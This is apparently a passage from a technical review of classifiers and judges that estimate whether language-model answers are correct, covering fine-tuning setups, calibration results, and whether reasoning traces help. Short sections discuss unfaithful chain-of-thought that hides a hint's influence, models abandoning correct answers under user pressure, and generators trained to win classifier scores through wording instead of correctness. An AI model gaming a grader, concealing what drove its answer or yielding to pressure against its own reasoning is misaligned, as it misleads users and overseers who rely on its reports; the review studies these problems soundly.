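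Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models on graded answers with both the question and the answer in the input. They compared three ways to do it:

- **Probe:** a small network reads the last layer of a language model whose weights stay fixed.
- **LoRA:** the same small network, but training also adjusts the language model.
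- **LoRA with a prompt:** the input ends with a multiple-choice question about whether the answer is correct, and training adjusts the language model to choose "i" for no or "ii" for yes.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. If W is a matrix with d rows and k columns, the corrected matrix is

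W + (α / r) × BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions. When the model had to write its own answer, good results required adjusting the language model, and the version with a prompt did best overall. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000, which matters when experts must be paid to grade them.

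Kapoor and colleagues also had to stop the fine-tuned model from becoming overconfident, so they added a penalty to the training loss that grows as the model's predictions move away from the original model's. Averaged over six base models, the penalty made the probabilities much better calibrated, cutting ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%. It made the models only slightly better at ranking answers, raising AUROC from 70.2% to 71.6%.

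### A recipe for a classifier that covers eight generators

Xiao and colleagues used the same basic design but trained one classifier on the answers of several generators. Their base model was Qwen3-8B. Each training example is a single text with these parts, in order:

1. A statement that the task is to grade the responses of a named generator, such as Gemma3-27B.
2. The question.
3. The generator's full response, including any reasoning it wrote.
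4. An instruction to reply only "yes" or "no", in lowercase, depending on whether the response correctly answers the question.
5. The correctness label, written as "yes" or "no".

For the Toyota claim, the text would contain the question, Qwen3-8B's reasoning and its answer of 1958, followed by the label "no". When the classifier scores a new claim, the text has no label, and the score is the probability that the model gives to "yes" as the next token.

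The training loss covers only the final "yes" or "no", because otherwise the model would also learn to reproduce the questions and the responses, some of which are wrong. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.82 and "no" 0.18, the loss is 0.20 when the response is correct and 1.71 when it isn't. Among claims that the classifier can't tell apart, the average loss is lowest when the probability of "yes" equals the share that are correct, so training on yes-or-no labels can produce usable probabilities.

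The main settings of the two studies are below.

| Setting | Kapoor and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and their chat versions | Qwen3-8B |
| Graded answers | About 20,000, from 16 benchmarks | About 10,000 per generator |
| Target tokens | "i" and "ii" | "no" and "yes" |
| LoRA rank, α and dropout | 8, 32 and 0.1 | 32, 16 and 0 |
| Loss | Classification loss plus a penalty for moving away from the base model | Cross-entropy |
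| Later correction of the scores | Temperature scaling, fitted on 2,000 examples | Optional, fitted on 5% of the data |

Xiao and colleagues applied LoRA to the query and value matrices in the network's attention layers. They made one pass through the data, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16. The eight generators were Llama3.1-8B, Llama3-70B, Gemma3-27B, Qwen3-8B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the multi-model classifier on the eight sets of graded answers combined, about 80,000 examples. For comparison, they trained a single-model classifier on each set with the same settings.

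Batch size strongly affected calibration. For a single-model classifier that judged Qwen2.5-7B, ECE was 0.025 at a batch size of 16, compared with 0.146 at 1 and 0.102 at 128. Accuracy fell steadily as the batches grew, from 0.810 at a batch size of 1 to 0.750 at 128. This is probably because batch size sets the number of updates in one pass through the data. With 10,000 examples, a batch size of 1 gives 10,000 updates, which may make the model overconfident, while a batch size of 128 gives only 79, so the model may barely learn the task. Anyone who uses a different amount of data or another learning rate should therefore check calibration again rather than assume that a batch size of 16 will work best.

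The generator's name lets the classifier learn, for example, that one generator is weak at law and another at algebra. When Xiao and colleagues removed the name from a version whose only other inputs were the question and the chosen letter, performance fell modestly, with accuracy dropping from 0.789 to 0.763 and AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

### How well it worked on MMLU

These are the results on the MMLU test questions for two of the generators:

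| Method | Gemma3-27B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Llama3.1-8B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained "yes" probability | 0.789 | 0.197 | 0.707 | 0.741 | 0.219 | 0.807 |
| Single-model classifier | 0.796 | 0.037 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.017 | 0.857 |
| Multi-model classifier | 0.836 | 0.029 | 0.865 | 0.820 | 0.023 | 0.890 |

Gemma3-27B answers 78.8% of MMLU questions correctly, so a rule that accepts all its answers would have an accuracy of about 0.788. The untrained probability is no better than that rule. The single-model classifier is more accurate than the rule by less than one percentage point, which is close to the sampling error for a test of this size. The multi-model classifier is more accurate than the rule by almost five points, or about 170 more correct verdicts over the whole test.

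The single-model classifier improved much more in AUROC and ECE than in accuracy, so its scores would still help a developer choose the least certain tenth of answers to send to a person.

Gemma3-27B is also the most favourable case for the multi-model classifier. Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison for all eight generators with a different random seed, and accuracy gains over the single-model version ranged from 0.009 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.038 for Gemma3-27B. Average accuracy rose from 0.807 to 0.829 and average AUROC from 0.825 to 0.866, with both improving for every generator. Calibration hardly changed. Average ECE fell from 0.026 to 0.024, but it was slightly worse for three generators.

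It is less clear why the multi-model classifier does better. It may learn something general from seeing the mistakes of different generators, or it may benefit from eight times as many examples and updates. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of more updates by training both kinds of classifier until their performance on held-out data stopped improving. On Llama3.1-8B's answers, the single-model classifier rose to an accuracy of 0.822, about the same as the multi-model classifier had reached after one pass. The multi-model classifier rose to 0.845, so the number of updates doesn't explain the whole difference.

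The number of graded answers might still explain the difference between the two classifiers. However long it trained, the single-model classifier had only about 10,000 of them, while the multi-model classifier had about 80,000. A fairer test would train a classifier on 10,000 answers spread across the eight generators, or give the single-model version 80,000 answers from one generator. The reason matters little to a developer who already has the larger dataset, but someone deciding which labels to buy would want to know whether to grade answers from more generators or more answers from the one they use.

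### The cost compared with a large prompted judge

The classifier processes each text once and generates no text, because its score is the probability of the next token. Xiao and colleagues report that this takes about 0.125 seconds per claim, or 7.3 minutes for the 3,511 test claims.

Xiao and colleagues compared the classifier with a prompted judge built on Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large. For each new claim, the judge received the five most similar questions from the generator's record, along with the generator's responses and their grades. It then wrote an analysis and gave a percentage. This took about 2.6 seconds per claim, or roughly two and a half hours for the same test, and they note that a single run took more compute than training a single-model classifier.

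On Gemma3-27B's answers, the judge had an accuracy of 0.833, compared with 0.836 for the multi-model classifier. The judge's scores were less useful, with an AUROC of 0.796 and an ECE of 0.119. Without the five graded examples, its accuracy dropped to 0.807 and its AUROC to 0.725.

These times don't include producing the training data, which requires eight generators to write about 80,000 responses (some 16 million tokens) and another model to grade them. For checking a few hundred claims, a prompted judge is cheaper. But the better version of the judge also needs graded answers, because it retrieves its five examples from them. Once a developer has those labels, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on them adds little expense, and checking each claim then takes about a twentieth as long as with the judge.

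### Verifiers and reward models for mathematics

Researchers in mathematical reasoning train very similar models, called verifiers or outcome reward models. A verifier takes a problem and a worked solution as input and learns from labels for whether the final answer is right. A process reward model instead scores each step of the solution.

Developers typically use a verifier to pick the best of many solutions the generator has written to one problem. The problem's difficulty is the same for every solution, so the verifier has to detect differences between the solutions themselves. A correctness classifier compares claims across many questions, and it can get a good AUROC partly by detecting which questions are hard. P(IK) is the extreme case, because it can reach an AUROC of 0.864 without taking any answer as input, yet it would be useless for choosing between two solutions to the same problem.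 A high AUROC for a correctness classifier is therefore weak evidence that it would make a good verifier.

The same difference explains why reward models don't receive the generator's name. Xiao and colleagues point out that a response shouldn't earn a higher reward just because it comes from a model that is usually right. But that track record is legitimate evidence for estimating the probability that a claim is true. They argue that it matters most on very difficult questions. A reward model that can't determine the true answer can only guess, while a correctness classifier can still use how often the generator gets such questions right. This contrast seems overstated for verifiers trained on graded answers, since a verifier trained on one generator's solutions could learn which kinds of problem that generator gets wrong without seeing its name.

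Xiao and colleagues also note that reward models produce scores with no fixed range, which can't be read as probabilities. This is true of reward models trained on people's preferences. A verifier trained with cross-entropy on right and wrong solutions does produce a probability, but it depends on the proportion of right solutions in the training data. If the developer balanced right and wrong solutions, or sampled many solutions to each problem and kept only some, the scores need the same kind of correction as those of a classifier trained on the balanced *AutoHall* data.

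## Does seeing the reasoning improve the prediction?

A trained classifier seems to predict better when it can read the generator's full response, although the most direct comparison covers only one generator and one benchmark. Results for prompted judges are mixed. Seeing the reasoning leads many of them to accept more wrong answers, and leads some of the strongest to reject too many correct ones.

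### What each part of the input adds

Xiao and colleagues trained three versions of their classifiers. One received only the question, another received the question and the letter of the option that the generator chose, and the last received the question and the full response. These are the results for Llama3.1-8B's answers to MMLU questions:

| Input | Single-model: accuracy | AUROC | Multi-model: accuracy | AUROC |
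|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.704 | 0.735 | 0.720 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.745 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.792 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.890 |

A classifier that sees only the question can learn which questions are hard for the generator, but nothing about the answer. The multi-model version does slightly better here, probably because the same questions are hard for different generators. In ten MMLU subjects, the standard deviation of accuracy across the eight generators was below 5%.

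Seeing the answer letter lets the classifier use its own knowledge. If its parameters encode that option B is right, it can give a low score to a generator that chose C. Adding the letter raised accuracy by about 7 points for the multi-model classifier and 4 for the single-model one. Xiao and colleagues take this difference as a sign that a classifier's skill at applying its own knowledge carries over between generators. The AUROC results are weaker support for that interpretation, since AUROC rose by almost the same amount for both classifiers (0.071 and 0.075).

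The full response adds another 3 points for the multi-model classifier and almost 5 for the single-model one. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to the wording of the response, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But the response also contains facts and worked steps, which the classifier could compare with what it learned in training. The experiment can't separate the effect of this content from the effects of hedging, length and other features of style. That would require rewriting every response in the same style without changing its argument.

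A full response doesn't always include reasoning. Some MMLU responses work through a problem at length, but others may only restate the chosen option and elaborate on it. Xiao and colleagues did not run this comparison on TriviaQA, where responses averaged 70 tokens. The results therefore show that full responses help on exam questions, but not that a chain of thought helps on factual claims in general.

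How much a response helps also depends on the model used as the classifier. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge Llama3-70B's MMLU answers. With only the question, the two were about equally accurate, at 77.6% and 78.2%. With the response, accuracy rose to 80.7% for Llama3-70B (AUROC 0.788) and 84.4% for Qwen2.5-72B (AUROC 0.875). Qwen2.5-72B is better at MMLU, so it can recognize wrong answers more often. The gap was wider for Gemma3-4B's answers. A classifier built on Gemma3-4B judged them with 68.7% accuracy, and one built on Gemma3-27B reached 83.1%.

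### Why extra input should not hurt a trained classifier

Let p₁ be the true probability that a claim is correct given the question and the claim, and p₂ the probability given the reasoning as well. A classifier that reports p₁ has an expected Brier score equal to the average of p₁(1 − p₁), and the same formula applies to p₂. The difference between them is

Brier(p₁) − Brier(p₂) = average of (p₂ − p₁)²

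Seeing the reasoning can't worsen the expected Brier score if the classifier predicts the true probability of correctness given what it sees. Suppose each claim in a group has a 0.5 probability of being correct given the claim alone (p₁), and that adding the reasoning changes the probability (p₂) to 0.8 for half of them and 0.2 for the other half. The expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.16. If the reasoning contained no further evidence about correctness, p₂ would equal p₁ and the score would stay the same.

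When reasoning makes predictions worse, the problem is how the predictor uses it. A trained classifier can still misuse reasoning if it has too few training examples, or if the reasoning it is later given differs from the reasoning in its training data. But training at least penalizes it for rating wrong answers as correct because the reasoning is persuasive, while a prompted judge gets no such correction.

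### Prompted judges often accept more wrong answers

Tu and colleagues had ten language models judge the same answers with and without the generator's chain of thought. They sampled 500 questions from each of four datasets. Without reasoning first, the judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. A judge could therefore reject an answer by replying "uncertain" without judging it to be wrong.

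On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. Tu and colleagues report "overconfidence", which is the number of wrong answers that a judge accepted as a share of all answers. This figure depends on how many answers were wrong, so the table below converts it to a share of the wrong answers. Each cell gives the result without the reasoning, then with it.

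| Judge | Agreement with labels | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 0.73 → 0.76 |
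| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 0.81 → 0.74 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong ones can sometimes use it as evidence. The table clearly supports the claim about weak judges. Once they saw the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted almost everything, and GLM4-Z1-32B's agreement fell from the highest of all ten judges to a little over half.

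The second half is less convincing. Claude's agreement rose by 8 points when it saw the reasoning, but the share of correct answers it rejected rose from about 9% to 44%. Rejecting every answer would have given 76.8% agreement, so a judge that only became stricter would have gained too. Claude's balanced accuracy fell. Of the three judges that Tu and colleagues call strong, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved on this measure, and only slightly.

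Claude's gain also didn't extend to the other generators. On Natural Questions, its agreement stayed at 77.2% for Qwen3-14B's answers, fell from 73.0% to 70.4% for Qwen3-32B's, and fell from 90.0% to 55.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1's. When it saw DeepSeek's reasoning, Claude accepted 63% of the wrong answers, up from 12%, and 78% of the correct ones, down from 92%. The other five judges tested on DeepSeek's answers also got much worse.

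Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible even when it is wrong. *Variation in Verification* (2025) supports this explanation. In that study, weak generators more often made visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones reasoned coherently from an early mistake to a wrong answer.

The size of these effects is uncertain. In a separate experiment, Tu and colleagues again had Qwen3-8B judge its own answers to Natural Questions, and agreement was almost the same without the reasoning (63.4%) as with it (63.3%). Qwen3-8B had answered 36.6% of those questions correctly, compared with 23.2% in the main experiment. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so either the questions or the grading must have differed.

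Because most of the mathematics answers were correct, Tu and colleagues also tested six judges on a balanced set of 140 solutions to competition problems from MATH-500. Seeing the reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's agreement with the labels from 67.9% to 57.9% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%. Only Llama3-8B improved, from 52.9% to 63.6%.

### A lower bar or worse discrimination?

A judge that accepts more wrong answers may have become worse at telling them from correct ones, or it may just have become more likely to accept any answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and changed only the explanation that came with the answer. The main set had 180 answers, of which 96 were wrong.

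They used two measures from signal detection theory. If R_w is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, R_c is the share of correct answers it rejects, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

d′ = z(R_w) − z(R_c)

c = ½ × [z(R_w) + z(R_c)]

A higher d′ means that the judge is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. Without an explanation, the judges rejected on average 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 0.54 and a c of −0.46. With a chain of thought, they rejected 28.6% of the wrong answers and 11.7% of the correct ones, so d′ rose to 0.63 and c fell to −0.88. When Cai and colleagues calculated the changes judge by judge, the drop in c was clear, but the small rise in d′ could have been due to chance.

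The judges became slightly stricter when the explanation was generic text that could accompany any answer, and much stricter when it was reasoning copied from a different question. Deliberately persuasive arguments were no more convincing than plain justifications. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, though Luna became easier to mislead on a second dataset.

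When the same formulas are applied to Tu and colleagues' results, Claude's threshold for accepting Qwen3-8B's answers (c) rises from −0.37 to 0.64, while its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d′) falls from 1.88 to 1.59. Most of Claude's apparent improvement in using the reasoning came from this higher threshold. Qwen3-8B's threshold dropped, and its d′ fell from 1.02 to 0.65.

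This distinction matters for trained classifiers because training on graded answers, or adjusting the scores later, can easily correct a general tendency to accept answers with plausible explanations. But rescaling the scores or choosing a new threshold can't restore a lost ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The judges in Cai and colleagues' study mostly had the first problem.

### What happens when the reasoning contains irrelevant or false statements

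Natural chains of thought differ in many ways at once, so Tu and colleagues also edited them. To disrupt fluency, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth takes 365 days to orbit the Sun. To test factuality, they made some of these statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge accepted.

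| Judge | No reasoning | Original reasoning | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | One false statement at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The irrelevant statements lowered acceptance even when they were true. At the start of the reasoning, they cut it by 30 percentage points for both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly every answer. They usually had a smaller effect at the end. Making one of them false changed acceptance by at most 5 points.

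Adding more false statements lowered acceptance further for some judges, but there was no steady trend. GPT-4o accepted 7.8% of answers when the version was labelled as having three false statements and 23.4% when it was labelled as all false. The labels may be unreliable, because the printed text of the "all false" version contains only three false statements and the "three false" version contains four.

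Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factuality drive the judges' decisions. The evidence is stronger for fluency, but a list of unrelated facts at the start of an answer both makes it less fluent and suggests that something has gone wrong with the generator, which might make a careful human reader suspicious too. The factuality test is also narrow, because the false statements had nothing to do with the question. A false statement about Toyota's first US dealership would be much better evidence against the answer 1958. Checking such facts one by one is a separate method.

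### Doubt that shows in the text

Reasoning can show that the generator was uncertain. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) made the open reasoning model DeepSeek R1-32B produce longer reasoning before it answered 270 questions and stated its confidence. They then gave only the reasoning to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, to predict the generator's answer. If GPT-4o-mini spread its probability over several answers, they treated this as a sign of the generator's uncertainty.

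With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.851 for the generator's stated confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that almost all of the confidence signal is in the text. This slightly overstates the result, because the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57 and GPT-4o-mini may have used its own knowledge of the subject. Still, a small model extracted a useful signal from the reasoning without being asked whether the answer was right. Persuasive reasoning may bias the score less when the model predicts which answer the reasoning leads to than when it judges whether that answer is right.

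Asking the generator for a chain of thought also changes its answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning raised the MMLU accuracy of a small DeepSeek model from 54.6% to 77.4%. But the probability the model gave its chosen option became a worse guide to correctness, with AUROC falling from 0.718 to 0.642. The model was now highly confident in most of its remaining errors.

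*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a likely mechanism in models that answer questions about images. Once the reasoning has converged on a conclusion, the model assigns a high probability to repeating it, whether or not it is right. The generator's final probability should therefore be a less useful feature for a classifier after a long chain of thought. Cheng and colleagues left out detectors that need training, so their results don't show whether a classifier given the reasoning could make up for this loss.

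### Does it matter if the reasoning is unfaithful?

One objection to using the reasoning is that it may be unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues argued this in 2023, after finding that misleading hints in the prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), they also found that reordering the options of a multiple-choice question could have the same effect.

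*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models trained to reason. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

Later work disputes how much these tests show. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The tests also rely on a language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence, and the reasoning may mention a hint only to reject it. Human annotators agreed with only 36% of the acknowledgements that one such grader reported. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews other studies, which suggest that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

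Defenders of correctness classifiers can reply that the classifiers need only a stable statistical relation between the text and whether the claim is true, even if the text doesn't explain the answer. A rationale written after the answer can't have caused it, but a generator that is usually right about a subject may still write rationales with fewer wrong dates.

Podolak and Verma's results on factual questions support this reply. With about 220 tokens of reasoning, DeepSeek R1-32B was hardly more accurate than with none (53% compared with 51%), but the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Reasoning can apparently reveal a model's uncertainty even when it does little to improve the answers.

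The reply fails when the relation changes after training. Suppose that answers with orderly, confident reasoning were correct 90% of the time in the training data. In use, a fifth of the prompts suggest a wrong answer, and the generator gives that answer with equally orderly, confident reasoning. The classifier would still score all responses with such reasoning at 0.9, but only 72% of them would be correct. It could learn to lower its scores when a prompt suggests an answer, but only if it reads the whole prompt and its training data included such prompts. Training the generator to earn high scores from the classifier could also break the relation, by rewarding wording that raises the score whether or not the answer is correct.

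Pressure from users can also lead a model to give an answer that contradicts its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined conversations in which someone pushes a model to abandon a correct answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-32B gave in 12% of the time when it reasoned before replying. In about half of those cases, its reasoning still reached the right answer. A classifier that had learned to associate sound reasoning with correct claims could easily give these wrong answers high scores, unless it also checked that the claim matched the conclusion of the reasoning.

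### When only a summary is available

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the original text. The developers could still run a classifier on the full reasoning, but anyone else has to use the summary.

A summary made only from the reasoning can't contain more evidence about correctness than the reasoning does, and it may contain much less. A short summary of the Toyota example might give 1958 as the year of the first US sale but leave out that the model had considered 1957. A summarizing model could also add evidence from its own knowledge, for instance by correcting a date, but then the summary would no longer show what the generator wrote.

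Palod and colleagues tested the effect on people. They asked high school graduates, 25 in each condition, to judge answers to hard science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 53.8% with the answer alone, 56.2% with a summary and 60.4% with the full reasoning. Each condition had only about 200 judgments, so these differences could be due to chance.

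The paper describes reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative, though its figures suggest they are a little informative. People accepted 76.0% of the correct answers when they saw the full reasoning, up from 60.9% without it. The reported accuracies imply that they accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rate either way, about 55% with the reasoning and 53% without it.

Explanations helped people far more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Accuracy was 72.5% with a language model's explanation and 48.5% with its prediction alone, possibly because an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check the argument, whereas the science problems required knowledge that the participants lacked. Classifiers may also benefit more from reasoning when they are able to check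 it, since Qwen2.5-72B gained much more from the responses than Llama3-70B did.

Neither study measured how much worse a classifier performs when given a summary instead of the full reasoning. But a classifier trained on full reasoning shouldn't be used on summaries without new tests, because summarizing changes the wording and may omit some of the doubts. Training on summaries from the start would be safer, as would retesting the classifier whenever the developer changes the summarizing method.

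## Which features go with correct and incorrect claims?

Wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning, more hedging and less certain token probabilities. These features overlap, since uncertain text is often both longer and more hedged, so a study that looks at only one feature can easily attribute another's effect to it. Most of them separate correct from incorrect claims better than chance, but how well varies a lot with the task and the generator.

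### Counting the words in a rationale

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, built a classifier that uses only the words of a rationale. They had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label what teachers said in transcripts of school mathematics lessons. The six labels are types of "talk move", such as restating a student's words exactly, revoicing them in different words, or pressing the student for reasoning. A label counts as correct if it matches the one trained mathematics educators gave.

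The model was asked to write a short rationale only when it found a talk move, which produced 30,300 labels with rationales. The classifier can therefore catch a label that shouldn't be there, but not a talk move the model missed, because there is no rationale to check.

To turn each rationale into numbers, Ahtisham and colleagues used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which counts words and gives rare words more weight. In its basic form, the weight of word w in rationale d is

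weight = (count of w in d) × ln(N / n_w)

where N is the number of rationales and n_w is the number that contain w. A word that appears in every rationale gets a weight of zero, while a word that appears in one rationale in 50 gets ln 50, or about 3.9, each time it occurs. Each rationale becomes a list of 3,227 weights, nearly all of them zero, and the order of the words disappears.

A random forest of 100 decision trees did best of the five kinds of classifier trained on these lists. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the rationale contains "verbatim" and, if so, whether it also contains "not". Each tree is trained on a random sample of the training examples, and each test is chosen from a random subset of the words. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancels some of the errors.

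On 6,110 held-out labels, the forest had 0.807 precision, 0.854 recall, an F1 of 0.83 and 81.1% accuracy. Logistic regression, which only adds up one weight per word, was nearly as good, with an F1 of 0.80 and 78.7% accuracy. Most of the signal is therefore in single words rather than combinations of them.

These figures imply that about 54% of the test labels were in the target class. A rule that assigned every example to that class would have an accuracy of 54% but an F1 of 0.70. The forest clearly learned something, though less than its F1 of 0.83 might suggest.

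The paper is unclear about whether the target class was incorrect or correct labels. The abstract links the recall to finding incorrect labels, while the results section links it to keeping correct ones. If the target was incorrect labels, the forest caught 85% of the errors and wrongly rejected 24% of the correct labels. If the target was correct labels, the forest caught 76% of the errors and wrongly rejected 15% of the correct labels.

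The forest's F1 was above 0.85 for labels from o3 and GPT-5, but only 0.75 for those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that Claude's incorrect rationales may read more like its correct ones. But F1 also depends on how common the target class is, so the gap may exist because the three models had different error rates. If recall on each class matched the forest's overall figures, F1 would be 0.77 with the target class at 40% of the labels and 0.86 with it at 65%.

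### Do the words show doubt?

Ahtisham and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect rationales with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words in psychological categories. Causal words such as "because" and "therefore" appeared 0.18 times per 100 words in correct rationales and 0.12 times in incorrect ones. Hedges such as "might" and "could" were about five times as common in incorrect rationales, and words such as "think" and "realize" were about twice as common. The frequency of contrast words such as "but" and "however" did not differ significantly between the two groups.

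The causal words are too rare to help much in classifying individual claims. In rationales of about 20 words, roughly the length of the printed examples, these rates mean one causal word per 28 correct rationales and one per 42 incorrect ones.

The paper interprets the hedges as a sign of the model's uncertainty, and words such as "think" as the model describing its own mental state when it lacks evidence. But in some of its examples, these words describe the lesson being labeled. In one incorrect rationale, the teacher clarifies that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" because an object is floating, so "might" expresses no doubt about the label. In another, the "thinking" is the students'. Word counts can't distinguish these uses. Hedges may go with errors partly because tentative classroom talk is harder to label.

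The forest may not have used these words. Ahtisham and colleagues removed common English words before computing the weights, and standard lists of such words include "because" and often "might" and "could". Their list may have been shorter, since they report "because" as a marker for one of the labels.

Words that describe the classroom event look more informative. For the label "restating", the words "verbatim", "repeats" and "exactly" go with correct labels, while "clarify" and "rephrase" go with incorrect ones. One incorrect rationale for this label describes the teacher changing the student's words, which contradicts the definition of restating. In such cases, the classifier detects a mismatch between the label and the model's description of the event.

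That is possible because the evidence is in the transcript. The method benefits from a source text, as does the word overlap that Ye and Durrett measured, even though the classifier never sees the text. Without such a text, as in the Toyota example, a rationale built on a wrong date can agree perfectly with the wrong answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about claims that depend on knowledge of the world.

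### Two ways the test could flatter the classifier

A rationale usually reveals which label it supports. For example, "verbatim" suggests restating, and "classmate" suggests the teacher is asking students to respond to each other. If the models were usually right about some labels and usually wrong about others, the classifier could score well just by recognizing the label. Suppose one type of label is correct 80% of the time, another is correct 20% of the time, and each makes up half the labels. A classifier that recognized only the type would be 80% accurate, but it couldn't tell a correct label from an incorrect one of the same type.

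Training a separate forest for each label removes this shortcut. These specialist classifiers had an F1 of 0.86 for pressing for accuracy (although a figure caption gives about 0.93), 0.78 for restating, 0.48 for pressing for reasoning and 0.46 for getting students to relate to another's ideas. The general classifier's F1 on that last label was only 0.15, as one would expect if it identified the label and gave almost every case the same verdict. Specialists are clearly worth training, but the low scores also suggest that the overall F1 of 0.83 comes partly from differences between labels. A baseline given only the label and the generator would show how much.

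The other problem is that labels for the same utterance may end up in both the training and test data. Ahtisham and colleagues describe a random 80/20 split that keeps the same share of correct labels in both parts, but no step that keeps labels for the same utterance together. The roughly 10,500 distinct utterances have nearly three labels each on average. If an utterance has three labels and one is in the test set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set.

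Different models may use the same unusual word, such as "floating", to describe an utterance. The forest could learn that rationales with this word were wrong, then use the word to classify rationales in the test set. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same test questions for every generator. Splitting the classroom data by utterance, or preferably by lesson, would show how much the overlap matters.

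### Is longer reasoning a sign of error?

In the classroom study, incorrect labels usually came with longer rationales. *U-Space* (2026) found the same pattern in chains of thought. Across the pooled outputs of three models, the median incorrect chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. The two groups still overlapped heavily, so length only weakly predicts whether any single answer is correct.

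Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, used the length of the reasoning chain alone as a score, counting shorter chains as more likely to be correct. They tested six models trained to reason, all derived from Qwen2.5, on ten datasets including trivia, medicine and general exam questions. For one of them, OpenThinker2-32B, AUROC averaged 0.728 and ranged from 0.616 on a set of very hard exam questions to 0.810 on TriviaQA.

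This was about as good as asking a model to state its confidence, and it required no change to the prompt. When Devic and colleagues put the two signals on the same scale and added them, the sum beat either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons with the larger models.

Length could predict correctness only because hard questions need more steps and produce more errors. Devic and colleagues tested this on 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had graded for difficulty, and length still predicted correctness better than chance within each difficulty level. However, questions that GPT-4o grades as equally hard may not be equally hard for the generator, so the test doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause. A classifier that reads the question can already estimate some of this difficulty, so length would add less to its predictions.

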